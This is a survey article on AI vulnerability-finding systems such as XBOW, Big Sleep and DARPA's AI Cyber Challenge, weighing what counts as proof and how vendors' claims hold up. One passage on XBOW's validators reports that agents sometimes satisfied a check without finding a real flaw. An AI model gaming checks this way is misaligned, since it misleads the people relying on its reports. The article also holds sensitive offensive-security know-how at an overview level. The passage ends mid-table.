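# XBOW and other AI systems that find software vulnerabilities: Big Sleep, DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, startups and academic agents

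## How AI systems look for vulnerabilities, and what counts as proof

AI systems for finding vulnerabilities search other software for security flaws, using a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to decide where to look and what to try. For decades, skilled people did this work with the help of automatic tools that each caught a narrow range of mistakes. Since about 2024, models have taken over the searching in four kinds of effort. Startups sell it as a service; the best known, XBOW, attacks running web applications and became known for its rank on HackerOne, a platform where outsiders report flaws to companies. Google's Big Sleep reads source code, the text that programmers write. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, held the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair flaws with no human help. Universities and AI companies measure what more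 general agents and models can do.

In each case, a language model runs fairly ordinary security tools, and somebody has to separate real flaws from convincing but false reports. The published totals count different things, so they shouldn't be ranked by size. Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, listed 37,966 findings in open-source software on its disclosure dashboard on November 2, 2026. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines that figure as every distinct crash or suspicion the models produced, before anyone checked it. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a 2025 conference talk, XBOW's researcher Brendan Dolan-Gavitt gave a total of 174 vulnerabilities from one large scan, which counts reports to software makers. Google Project Zero, a security research team, announced one flaw when Big Sleep made its first real-world discovery in 2024, and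 the software's makers had already fixed it.

### Terms

The CVE Program, which runs the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, defines a vulnerability as a weakness in the logic of software or hardware that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability when exploited. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines the term more broadly to include weak procedures and internal controls. Both definitions depend on what an attacker could do. A crash that no attacker can exploit is a bug but not a vulnerability, and much of the argument over AI findings is about whether a given bug is a vulnerability.

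An imaginary online shop can supply most of the examples:

- A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner does not allow. The shop's site shows any customer the invoices of all the others.
- An *exploit* is a working attack that uses a vulnerability, here a script that downloads every invoice.
- A *zero-day* is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers when someone finds it, and a *one-day* is already public. If the maker of the shop's software has never heard of the invoice flaw, it is a zero-day. Once the maker has announced it and the shop has not yet installed the fix, it is a one-day.
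- A *CVE* is the public identifier given to a disclosed vulnerability, such as CVE-2026-5194 for a flaw in the cryptography library wolfSSL. Each identifier refers to one specific vulnerability, according to the CVE Program's *Terminology*.
- A *penetration test* is an authorised attack that shows an owner what an attacker could do. The shop hires a firm to break in and write up how it got there.
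- A *bug bounty* is a standing offer to outsiders: the shop pays or credits anyone who reports a vulnerability.
- *Fuzzing* means feeding a program very many malformed inputs to see which make it fail, say a million damaged product photos.
- *Black-box testing* examines a running system from outside, and *white-box testing* adds the source code. One tester gets only the shop's web address; another gets its code too.

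### How an agent works

An agent is a language model that can use tools repeatedly. The software around the model, called a harness, supplies the tools, instructions, memory and checks. The model proposes an action, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as text. This repeats until a check passes or the time or money runs out.

Google Project Zero published parts of such a run, in which Big Sleep examined SQLite, a widely used database engine. The team gave the model a recent code change and asked it to find related problems that the change had not fixed. The model wrote down a guess about where a similar mistake might be, read the relevant code through a browsing tool, then wrote a test input and ran it in a debugger. The test failed because it relied on a component missing from that build. The model read the error message, searched the code for a component that was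 present, and built a new test around it. Eventually the program crashed, and the model called a tool to report success, attaching an explanation.

The flaw found in this run was only loosely related to the change the model started from. The model's account of the problem was vague until the crash and became precise afterwards, which suggests that it relied heavily on the tool's feedback to diagnose the flaw.

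Automatic bug-finding is older than language models. In August 2016, DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, where seven machines spent more than eight hours finding and patching flaws in custom software and attacking one another's copies (DARPA, 2016). Mayhem, a system from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize without using a language model. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, by Mayhem's maker David Brumley (2018), describes how the system combined fuzzing with symbolic execution, which treats a program's input as an unknown and works out which values lead down each path through the code. Fuzzing ultimately found 67% of Mayhem's bugs, often after symbolic execution had reached a promising spot. An air gap prevented people from helping the machines. Mayhem then entered the DEF CON hacking contest against human teams and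 finished last of fifteen, with 72,047 points to the winners' 113,555, though it led some teams for two of the three days. Brumley attributed the result to machines looking only for the kinds of flaw that people have programmed them to look for. Language models loosen that limit but create a new problem, because they can describe flaws that do not exist.

### From a benchmark score to a break-in

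Brumley also ran Mayhem on 37,391 programs from the Debian operating system. It produced 2.6 million crashes, which came from 13,875 new bugs, and 250 exploits that opened a command line. Any of those numbers could have been reported as the main result, and language models add more kinds of result to choose from. It helps to rank results by how hard they would be to get without a real and useful discovery. From weakest to strongest, they are a known flaw reproduced on a benchmark, a planted flaw found in a contest, a new flaw confirmed by the finder's own check, a new flaw that the software's owner accepts or fixes, and a working attack on the product as shipped, with the owner's confirmation.

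A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers. Benchmarks are good for comparing models because every model gets the same problems and failures count. They are poor evidence of discovery, since a model may have seen the answers in training. Results also depend heavily on the grading. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026), a guide for developers, describes this for the related task of repairing flaws. The security company 1Password found that AI systems fully repaired complex vulnerabilities 26% of the time. When reviewers of that study counted patches that blocked the one supplied exploit, they got 86%, which they warned was far too generous. Another test, PatchBench, was designed with steps to guard against memorised fixes. The best agent solved 59% of its 213 tasks, and 67 tasks were solved by none of the agents.

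Contests with planted flaws avoid the problem of memorisation, at least where the organisers write new software, as DARPA did in 2016. The organisers also know what they planted, so they can count what a system missed, which nobody can do for real software. But a person chose the type and place of each flaw, and a system that finds those may not find mistakes that programmers made by accident and that years of review failed to catch.

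With the finder's own check, the flaws are new and nobody has an answer sheet. Dolan-Gavitt's talk explains why simply asking a model whether its finding is real works badly, using a medical test as the analogy. Suppose a test is right 99% of the time, for the sick and the healthy alike, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, 100 are sick and 99 of them test positive. Of the 999,900 healthy people, 9,999 also test positive. The chance that a positive result is correct is then

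$$\frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999} \approx 1\%.$$

Vulnerabilities are rare, so even a fairly accurate judge can produce mostly false positives, or reports of flaws that don't exist. XBOW addressed this with a validator, a separate check written in ordinary code with no AI. In the simplest version, XBOW hides a long random string somewhere an attacker should never reach, and the agent proves it got in by returning the string.

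This is strong evidence, but where XBOW could not plant anything, its validators had to rely on evidence the agent supplied, and agents sometimes passed without finding a flaw. One validator opened a web address and treated a pop-up message as proof that an attacker could run code in a visitor's browser. It did not check the type of address, and an agent supplied one that produced the pop-up by itself. Retrieving a hidden string also doesn't prove that the access was unintended, because some home storage products let users read any file on the machine by design.

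A finder's check also doesn't show how much luck went into finding a flaw. XBOW attacked each application in its scan 100 times for each of several types of flaw. If a single attempt has a 1% chance of success, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. A flaw found this way is still real, but it shows what a large search can find and tells us little about how reliable one attempt is.

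Without a validator, "confirmed" can mean very little. When Anthropic's Mythos model examined curl, a data-transfer tool with more than twenty billion installations, the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, recounts in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the curl security team worked on them for several hours and accepted only one. Three of the other four were false positives.

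Anthropic now sends many of its findings to six outside security firms, which review them after the finder's own check and before the software's owner judges them. By November 2026 the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 6,009 of them valid, or 94.2%. That is far fewer false alarms than the base-rate argument predicts, and it suggests that models have become much better at telling whether something is broken. But the reviewed findings are only about a sixth of the total, and Anthropic gives priority to those that look serious, so the rate may not hold for the rest. The valid findings also include duplicates and real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix.

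The owner of the software has to decide whether the flaw matters, which is a harder question. In November 2026 an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as "just bugs". Three others were not bugs, and the last was wrong in a way that following it would have introduced the weakness it described. So 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. Part of the gap arose because curl had raised its bar for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

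Severity ratings have fallen under review elsewhere as well. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May report on its programme to secure important software, covers 1,752 findings that Mythos had rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, judged 90.6% of them valid but only 62.4% high or critical.

A CVE is not conclusive proof either. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, one of the bodies that assign CVEs, notes that the programme leaves many edge cases to the assigner's judgement. Some maintainers also fix flaws without requesting a CVE. A fix is better evidence because it takes the owner effort, but fixes come slowly and are hard to count. Anthropic's dashboard showed 629 of 5,087 reported findings as patched. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger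 after the same update.

VulnCheck, which tracks vulnerabilities that criminals and spies use, counted 14 of 1,061 AI-assisted discoveries as exploited in the first half of 2026. That is 1.3%, roughly the rate for all vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026). This is evidence against AI discoveries being unusually dangerous. It is weaker evidence that they are trivial, since attackers never get to use a flaw that defenders find and fix in time.

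A working attack on the shipped product is the hardest proof to dispute. The model is Pwn2Own, a contest in which entrants must break into a laptop that the organisers have set up with a fully patched operating system and the latest browser. Brumley describes a human hacker who did this to three browsers in 2016 and earned $145,000. Big Sleep's proof of the SQLite flaw was a step weaker. The crash occurred in a test build with extra internal checks switched on, and the team judged the flaw "likely exploitable" in a normal build. The developers fixed it on the day of the report, before it reached an official release, so there was no shipped product to attack. Even a successful break-in shows only that an attack worked once. The number of failed attempts and the preparation behind the successful one may go unreported.

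### Four questions for every effort

The level of proof is therefore not enough to judge a result. Readers also need to know what the system attacked, what access it had, who judged the result, and what work people did.

Targets vary enormously in difficulty. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Greg Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, needed six hours and two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin used by more than 40,000 sites. Mythos found one vulnerability in curl, which is among the most heavily audited programs in the world. Finders also choose their targets. XBOW began its scan with about 25 million entries in Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software, and used a language model to help rank them, partly by whether they suited the attacks it would try.

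The access an AI system is given can affect how many vulnerabilities it finds, but the total doesn't show this. XBOW's agents attack running applications, but for the Docker Hub scan XBOW also gave them the source code where it could, because they do better with it. Its staff also changed default passwords, because many early "solves" consisted of logging in as the administrator.

Whoever finds a vulnerability often holds most of the evidence and has a decent reason not to publish it, since details of an unpatched flaw help attackers. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that Anthropic's refusal to release details left outsiders with little more than "trust us". Anthropic partly addresses this with a ledger containing a hash of each listed finding, a short fingerprint computed from the full description. Once the description is released,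 anyone can check that it matches the hash. This shows whether Anthropic has changed its claim, but someone still has to examine the finding to judge whether the claim is right, and that review is now the expensive part. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, cites an estimate by Contrast Security for one large business application of $315 in fees for an AI scan that produced 3,560 findings, and $128,000 in labour to review them. curl ended its bug bounty in February 2026 after a flood of invented reports.

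Human work is the hardest of the four to see from outside. For the SQLite run, Google's researchers picked the target, gathered recent code changes, removed the trivial ones by hand and adapted the instructions. XBOW's staff hid strings by hand to catch flaws that expose one user's private data to another. Dolan-Gavitt found that the hardest step to automate was tracking down maintainers and sending them reports. Wolf and Cochran (2026) report in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked reports for six projects. Anthropic says human triage and review is the step that limits how many vulnerabilities it can disclose.

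## XBOW and other security startups

XBOW holds that the proof of a flaw is a working attack on a running system, as judged by the system's owner. Oege de Moor, who created the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, founded the company in January 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *Autonomous Offensive Security Firm XBOW Raises $120M at $1B+ Valuation*. A customer gives XBOW the address of a web application, and AI agents try to break into it. XBOW has a strong public record, but the company has often made claims about that record that its own figures don't support.

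### How XBOW finds and checks flaws

HackerOne offers hundreds of thousands of possible targets, so XBOW first had to choose among them. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes how it did this in 2025. Every bug bounty has rules about what outsiders may attack, and XBOW used language models and some manual work to turn those rules into a list of permitted sites. This went wrong at least once, when a programme that banned automatic scanners removed XBOW. The company then scored each site on signals such as login forms, firewalls and the number of pages an agent could reach. It also compared screenshots and page contents to group near-identical copies of a site, since a flaw in one copy probably exists in the others.

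In *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong*, Ziegler (2026) describes how XBOW's long-running coordinator divides the test into hundreds of narrow tasks and hands them to short-lived agents. Each agent starts fresh, so a mistake in one attempt doesn't affect the others. In one case the agents needed 48 steps to turn a low-severity flaw into a way of reading a file from the server. Ziegler, who works at XBOW, argues that this design matters as much as the model. Ziegler reports that switching to GPT-5 alone more than doubled XBOW's performance, but gives no comparable figure for the design.

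When an agent reports a possible vulnerability, a validator checks it. For cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run the attacker's script in another visitor's browser, the agent has to supply a web address. An automated browser opens it to see whether the script runs on the expected site. For SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands to the database behind a site, the agent has to supply one request that makes the database pause for one second and another that makes it pause for five. The validator repeats both and measures the difference in response time. The check is the same for every application, but an agent can work out how to produce the evidence in an unusual one, which a traditional scanner can't.

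XBOW does this because of the base-rate problem, which Dolan-Gavitt illustrated with a medical test. If 1 web page in 1,000 is vulnerable, a model that judges pages correctly 99% of the time will flag 99 vulnerable pages and 999 safe ones in every 100,000, so only about 9% of its alarms are true. At 99.9% accuracy, still only half are true. A well-written check in ordinary code does much better because it almost never flags a safe page.

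The argument is weaker when something has already filtered the candidates. If 1 in 10 of the pages that reach the judge is vulnerable, the 99% accurate judge is right about 92% of the time when it reports a vulnerability. So a model could be a decent judge of findings that an agent has already tested. Dolan-Gavitt acknowledged in 2025 that non-AI checks might eventually become unnecessary, and XBOW says some of its validators use a language model.

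Validators also restrict what the system can report. For a flaw that exposes a server's files, Dolan-Gavitt described a choice between a loose check, which lets through more false positives, and a strict one, which rejects more real flaws. Some kinds of flaw can hardly be checked automatically. Cross-site scripting, which is easy to check with a browser, made up just over half of XBOW's reports from its scan of open-source software. That may be partly because the flaw is common, but the ease of checking it probably contributed.

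### The benchmark and the open-source scan

XBOW's first big test was a set of 104 small web applications that it commissioned from penetration-testing firms. Each has a vulnerability and a hidden string that proves an attack succeeded. In August 2024 XBOW published a comparison with five professional testers, who had 40 hours to solve as many as they could. XBOW solved 85% and finished in 28 minutes. The most senior tester, with more than twenty years' experience, also solved 85%. The next best solved 59%, and the five testers together solved 87.5%.

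The senior tester beat XBOW on the hardest scenarios, which the company attributed to human creativity and understanding of context. The result is weak evidence for a general human advantage. *Mako* (2026), a paper about another attack agent, counts 45 easy, 51 medium and only 8 hard scenarios, so each hard one accounts for 12.5 percentage points of the score on hard scenarios.

The scenarios were new in 2024, so no model could have memorised the answers. XBOW released them publicly that September, and the test has since become much less useful for telling systems apart. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, on all 104 scenarios with the GPT-5 model and no special security tools. Codex solved 70 on each of two passes, at under $28 a pass. It solved 81 (78%) on at least one pass, close to the 85% that was remarkable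 in 2024. The researchers planted new hidden strings each time, so Codex couldn't have recited old ones, though GPT-5 may have seen published solutions. Keygraph reports in *Benchmark results* that its agent Shannon solved 100 of the 104, in a version with the hints removed.

XBOW next scanned open-source applications from Docker Hub. When Dolan-Gavitt presented the results, 22 of the 174 reported flaws had CVEs, and XBOW had about 650 more issues to report. These were new flaws in real software, including well-known projects such as Apache Tomcat. But XBOW's Waisman (2025) conceded in *XBOW on HackerOne* that open-source web applications tend to be smaller and simpler than the systems large companies run. Security researchers wanted to know how XBOW would do against live systems without source code, so the company turned to HackerOne.

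### What happened to the HackerOne reports

By June 2025 XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports. The outcomes that XBOW listed add up to 1,044.

| Outcome | Reports | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | The company dealt with the flaw |
| Triaged | 303 | The company acknowledged the flaw but mostly went no further |
| New | 33 | No outcome yet |
| Pending | 125 | The company still had to review the report |
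| Duplicate | 208 | The company already had a report of the flaw |
| Informative | 209 | The company did not accept it as a flaw to act on, in many cases because its rules excluded that type |
| Not applicable | 36 | Invalid or out of place; XBOW's team closed most of these itself |

Excluding new and pending reports, companies accepted 433 of 886 (49%), counting both resolved and triaged reports as accepted. This rate understates the agents' accuracy, because a duplicate is usually a real flaw that somebody else reported first. Excluding duplicates raises the rate to 64% (433 of 678), and counting them as correct raises it to 72% (641 of 886).

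These are good results for a machine attacking unfamiliar live systems from outside, but they don't fit XBOW's statement in the same post that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners". On the most generous count, 28% of the reports with an outcome were marked informative or not applicable. XBOW could fairly defend its validators by replying that many of those reports described real flaws that a company's rules excluded, but the owners still didn't confirm the reports.

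XBOW's severity figures need similar care. XBOW said that programme owners had classified its submissions from the previous 90 days as 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. These add up to 885, but companies had accepted or marked as duplicates only 641 reports, so more than 200 of the ratings must belong to reports that companies had rejected or not yet decided on.

The company also called XBOW a penetration tester that "requires no human input", but its security team reviewed every report before submission. XBOW says it did this to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. Ziegler repeated the claim in 2026 ("No human in the loop"), then explained that people reviewed the reports but took no part in finding or exploiting the flaws. This narrower claim is plausible, but neither account includes the number of reports the reviewers held back, so the acceptance rate measures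 the combined work of the agents and reviewers.

XBOW has also come to overstate its number-one rank. In June 2025 the system topped HackerOne's US leaderboard. In August Waisman announced that it had come first globally for the second quarter, and said XBOW would stop trying to climb the rankings. The company now advertises on its website that HackerOne "ranked" it "above every human researcher", without giving a date or period. That was true for one quarter. The leaderboard is also a poor measure of skill, because XBOW can scan thousands of applications at once and a person can't. On the 104 scenarios, where XBOW and five people had the same targets, it tied with the best of them.

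### Breaking into Chrome

XBOW's strongest result came in August 2026, against a much harder target, Google's Chrome browser. Chrome runs the code in web pages inside two nested sandboxes, barriers that keep a malicious page from reaching the rest of the computer. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) describes an attack that crossed both by combining three zero-days. The first gave it control of memory inside the inner sandbox. The second, in the code for animated images, let it write outside that sandbox. The third, in Chrome's crash handler, which runs outside both sandboxes, let it start a program on the victim's Windows computer. The victim only had to load a page. In the demonstration, on Chrome's beta version, the page opened the calculator.

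Google confirmed and fixed all three flaws and paid $250,000, its top reward, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026). Google's release notes credit Dolan-Gavitt for two of them. This is very strong evidence because the flaws formed a complete attack on a major product, and the product's owner confirmed them and paid for them.

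The cost and speed are harder to interpret. XBOW built the attack between August 2 and August 7, and estimates from its logs that it spent roughly $40,000 on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. Dolan-Gavitt compares those six days with the six to nine months that a team of four would have needed before language models. But XBOW had set itself the challenge in January, and its first complete Chrome attack took two months, so the six days measure how fast a practised team could do it again. The team also had spare vulnerabilities ready. The Hacker News reported that XBOW substituted one when it turned out that Google already knew about a flaw the attack used.

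XBOW split the work into separate searches, one for each barrier, instead of asking one agent for a finished attack. Agents read Chrome's source code, tested ideas and wrote the first versions of each stage. XBOW's researchers chose the targets, supplied context, challenged results, redirected searches and decided which pieces to join. 蕃新聞's *XBOW因發現影響十億使用者的漏洞而獲獎* (2026), a Taiwanese site's copy of XBOW's press release, describes the award as the first of its kind for an autonomous platform. "Autonomous" overstates it, given how much the researchers steered the work. The platform's role is also unclear, because the logs XBOW used to calculate the cost came from Codex, the same general coding agent that did well on the 104 scenarios. The exploit is excellent evidence of what a skilled researcher can do with a strong public model, but much weaker evidence about the product XBOW sells.

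The security firm Calif had built a Chrome attack a few months earlier. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes a combination of five flaws that three people working part-time took about three months to find and exploit, using Gemini, Claude and Codex. Google paid $117,000 in all. The attack didn't get as far as XBOW's, because it ended in the part of Chrome that handles graphics, which still has restricted access to the computer. But the researcher who found the flaws had almost no background in browsers.

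Calif is unusually specific about where the models needed help. The team thought its most important decision was what information to give them. Claude tried many strategies for adapting the attack from a test program to the full browser but failed until a researcher gave it a hint of a few words, after which it solved the problem at once. Claude also pointed the researchers to a mathematical result that made it possible to recover exact data from the computer's memory, which they hadn't known how to do. Calif's attack was ready in early June and XBOW's in August, with a newer model, so the difference in speed may be partly due to the model as well as to XBOW's practice.

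### XBOW's customers and rivals

XBOW raised $155 million in 2026 at a valuation above $1 billion, bringing its total to more than $270 million, according to SecurityWeek's *Autonomous Offensive Security Firm XBOW Raises $35 Million*. In May XBOW said it had more than 100 customers, several of which were also investors. On its website, XBOW now reports more than 150 security teams and over 14,000 zero-days in customers' applications. Outsiders can't check any of these totals. Almost any previously unknown flaw in a company's own application counts as a zero-day, so the 14,000 isn't comparable to a count of zero-days in software that millions of people use.

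Some rivals have attracted more money. Horizon3.ai raised $250 million in August 2026 at a valuation above $2 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Horizon3.ai raises $250M at $2B-plus valuation for autonomous pentesting* (2026). Armadin was valued at over $2.5 billion after new funding, according to Business Standard's *AI cybersec startup Armadin valued at over $2.5 bn after new funding* (2026). These figures reflect investors' expectations and are weak evidence of how many flaws either company finds.

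XBOW concentrates on web applications, while Horizon3.ai's system continuously attacks a customer's whole network (Dina, 2026, *Horizon3 hits $2bn for AI that hacks your own network*). Theori, a security company that also entered DARPA's contest, makes Xint, which looks for possible vulnerabilities in an application's source code and then tests them on the running system. XBOW can also use source code, but only to guide its attacks on a live application.

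Theori's Leano (2026), in *How Does Xint Compare to Other AI AppSec Solutions*, puts Xint's false-positive rate below 25%, while XBOW's Ziegler claims zero. Both figures come from the sellers, and they measure different things. Xint reports a flaw when it can explain step by step how an attacker would reach it, while XBOW reports one only when it has a working attack. XBOW's rule should produce fewer false alarms but miss more flaws, so a buyer would need the rates of both false alarms and missed flaws to choose between them. The HackerOne record shows that owners sometimes reject findings that passed XBOW's validator.

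Calif has stronger outside confirmation than these rivals because Google paid it. Hacktron, another startup, says OpenAI is working with it to find flaws in OpenAI's systems. This suggests that a demanding customer takes Hacktron seriously, but a contract doesn't confirm any particular finding. Hacktron also compared models on 15 vulnerabilities that the makers of Fider, an open-source application, had patched. Its *Security research & insights* reports that the leading closed models still did best, but openly available ones were catching up fast. Fider's patches are good evidence that the flaws were real, but this is a benchmark result because the flaws were already known.

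In *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit*, Hacktron's Pedhapati had three model configurations attack the part of Chrome that handles web pages. Only the strongest version of GPT-5.6 produced a complete exploit, with "limited nudges" and after processing about 2.1 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). XBOW's attack went further, also escaping to the rest of the computer, and Hacktron judged its own results. Still, the experiment suggests that the human steering Calif had to do in the spring was already becoming less necessary.

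### Flaws in how a business works

Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, thinks people still have an important advantage over AI in testing business logic, meaning the rules by which a company operates. In an interview for *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), she said that AI is good at finding familiar types of flaw at scale but less reliable with business logic. In the imaginary shop, the refund form might work exactly as its programmer intended and still let a customer claim the same refund twice. To notice the problem, a tester has to know what the shop meant to allow. Sprague would not predict how long the human advantage will last.

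HackerOne's survey of security researchers fits this view. In it, 72% named business logic as their fastest-growing category, and 68% said AI had pushed them towards more complex flaws. But 85% were also building their AI skills, so some of the business-logic findings probably came from people working with AI. HackerOne's business also depends on human researchers, which gives Sprague a reason to be optimistic about them.

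Some evidence points the other way. An XBOW agent got around the permission rules in Redmine, a project-management system, and reached information it shouldn't have seen. In 15 of the 104 scenarios, a user can reach someone else's data by changing an identifier, a flaw much like the one that exposed the shop's invoices. Shannon failed only four of the 104, so it must have solved at least 11 of those 15. Leano lists business logic among the flaws that both Xint and XBOW cover, but gives no numbers for either.

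In the Redmine test and the benchmark, though, a person had already marked what was off limits by hiding a string there. The agents showed that they could break a rule once someone had defined it, which is easier than working out an unwritten rule about refunds. Dolan-Gavitt said in 2025 that business logic flaws are inherently difficult to validate automatically, and suggested agents that plant the strings themselves as future work. To do this reliably, an agent would have to understand what the business intended, and that understanding is most of the advantage Sprague describes.

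## Google's Big Sleep and DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

XBOW's customers pay it to test their own applications, so most of those findings help only one company. Google and DARPA have concentrated on the source code of widely used software, where one fix protects everyone who installs the update. DARPA's contest gave more points for patching a flaw than for finding it, because users aren't protected until someone fixes the code. At the contest's semifinal in August 2024, an entrant, Team Atlanta, found a real flaw in SQLite, which inspired Google's researchers to try Big Sleep on SQLite too.

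### From Naptime to Big Sleep

Big Sleep grew out of Project Naptime, a Google Project Zero framework that gave language models the tools of a human vulnerability researcher. The tools were the code browser, debugger and reporting tool that Big Sleep later used on SQLite, plus a Python interpreter for calculating exact inputs. Naptime beat the best earlier results on CyberSecEval 2, a security benchmark from Meta. Google DeepMind then joined the project, which became Big Sleep.

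Big Sleep's SQLite search started from recent code changes because "find a flaw in this program" gives a model very little guidance. A change gives it a specific idea to test, which is that if programmers made a mistake there, they probably made a similar one nearby. Google Project Zero noted that attackers kept exploiting close variants of patched flaws, and that fuzzing wasn't catching those variants.

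The flaw Big Sleep found involved a field that normally holds a column number but sometimes holds −1 as a special marker. One function didn't allow for the marker and could write outside the reserved memory. People had fuzzed SQLite for years, so the team looked into why fuzzing had missed the flaw. It was partly because one public fuzzing setup left out the affected component, another used an older version of the code, and few people seemed to run the setup that could have reached the flaw. The team then ran a fuzzer on the right target for 150 hours of processor time and still didn't find it. Fuzzers favour inputs that reach new code, which didn't help much here.

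The comparison is fairly weak because it used a general-purpose fuzzer, which spends most of its time on invalid database commands. The team thought that a fuzzer built for a specific target would probably find vulnerabilities at least as well as Big Sleep. They made that judgement in 2024, when Big Sleep ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is much weaker than today's models.

In July 2025 Google announced another SQLite vulnerability, CVE-2025-6965. Google said its threat analysts had seen signs that attackers were preparing to use a zero-day but couldn't tell which flaw it was, and that Big Sleep identified it in time for a fix. The fix is good evidence that the flaw was real, but Google didn't name the attackers or publish the signs, so outsiders have to trust its account of the planned attack.

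### Big Sleep and CodeMender in 2026

Big Sleep's first large batch of results was twenty flaws in open-source software, including the video toolkit FFmpeg and the image toolkit ImageMagick, according to Techzine's *Google's AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source*. Google said that the agent found and reproduced every flaw by itself, and that a human expert checked each report before it went out. People screened XBOW's HackerOne reports in much the same way.

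Google has since paired Big Sleep with CodeMender, an agent that writes patches. When Google DeepMind introduced CodeMender in October 2025, the project had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects over six months (Google DeepMind, 2025). Google later began offering it to customers. CodeMender checks that a flaw is real by building an exploit and running it in an isolated environment, according to *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* (Poireault, 2026). This standard of proof is close to XBOW's, although CodeMender starts from source code.

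According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), Big Sleep and CodeMender examine changes to Chrome's code every 24 hours, and in May 2026 this stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities, one of them critical, from reaching users. Chrome's developers also fixed 1,072 security bugs in versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined.

Big Sleep did not find all 1,072. In early 2026, Chrome's security team built a separate system that repeatedly searches the whole browser. It used Gemini at first, and the team later added other models. The system found a flaw more than 13 years old that could have let an attacker who controlled one part of the browser read files on the computer. Outside researchers report bugs as well, and Google says fuzzing remains especially good at finding bugs that arise from interactions between distant parts of the code.

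For Chrome, agents propose several candidate fixes, another agent criticises them, and others write tests before a developer reviews the result. Sorting each incoming report used to take a person from five minutes to more than half an hour. Google estimates that automating this saves hundreds of hours of work a month.

### How DARPA's contest worked

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge ran from 2023 to 2025 and went further than Google in removing people from the process, at least during the contest. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *SoK*, drawing on the finalists' code, the organisers' database and discussions with the teams. Many of them work at Georgia Tech, which supplied part of the winning team, so they aren't disinterested, but they are quite critical of every finalist.

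A semifinal reduced 42 teams to seven. In the final, each team's entry, which DARPA calls a cyber reasoning system, ran for about 143 hours with no human intervention allowed. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The systems worked on 53 challenges made from real open-source programs written in C and Java. Some challenges covered a whole program, and others, much like Big Sleep's SQLite task, covered a single code change. The organisers based most of the planted flaws on old ones but wrote them by hand so that the language models couldn't have memorised the answers.

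Systems earned points for four things:

- An input that makes the program crash or misbehave, as proof of a vulnerability, earned 1 to 2 points.
- A patch that removed the flaw and kept the program working earned 3 to 6 points.
- A correct judgement on whether a supplied bug report was true earned 0.5 to 1 point.
- A "bundle" that correctly linked the proof, patch and report for one flaw earned up to 7 points, and a wrong link could cost as many.

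The value of the first three fell by up to half as the deadline approached. Organisers tested each patch against the crashing inputs from all seven teams, so a patch that blocked only its own team's input could fail.

A further multiplier punished inaccurate submissions. A system that was right 50% of the time lost about 6% of its points on a challenge, and one that was right 40% of the time lost about 13%. These figures fit the formula

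$$1-(1-r)^4,$$

where $r$ is the share of submissions that were accurate. This was a deliberately gentle penalty, meant to encourage experiments while discouraging spam. Real maintainers are much less tolerant. curl closed its bug bounty over invented reports, whereas a contest entrant with one false submission for every true one would have kept 94% of its score.

### Fuzzers and language models together

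Five of the seven finalists ran two kinds of search together. In one, fuzzers tried huge numbers of inputs. When a fuzzer got stuck, for example because the program accepted only files in a complicated format, a language model read the code and wrote a short script to generate suitable inputs. In the other, a language model looked for likely flaws in the code and tried to write inputs that would trigger them. When an input failed, a fuzzer could often start from it and make small changes until the program crashed. Most of these systems also showed the model which parts of the program the fuzzer had reached.

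The top three teams differed mainly in how much they trusted language models. Team Atlanta's Atlantis combined many independent methods, on the theory that one would work where another failed. It had eight patching agents and stopped when any of them produced a valid patch. Trail of Bits, a New York security firm, built Buttercup, which divided the work into fixed steps and used language models only where older tools fell short. The firm avoided expensive reasoning models because it thought cheaper ones would be good enough for small, well-defined tasks. Theori, which now sells Xint, gave its agents the most freedom. Its system, RoboDuck, kept a list of suspected flaws and sometimes patched one without ever making the program crash.

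| System | Points for proofs | Points for patches | Final score | Accurate patches | Stopped working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
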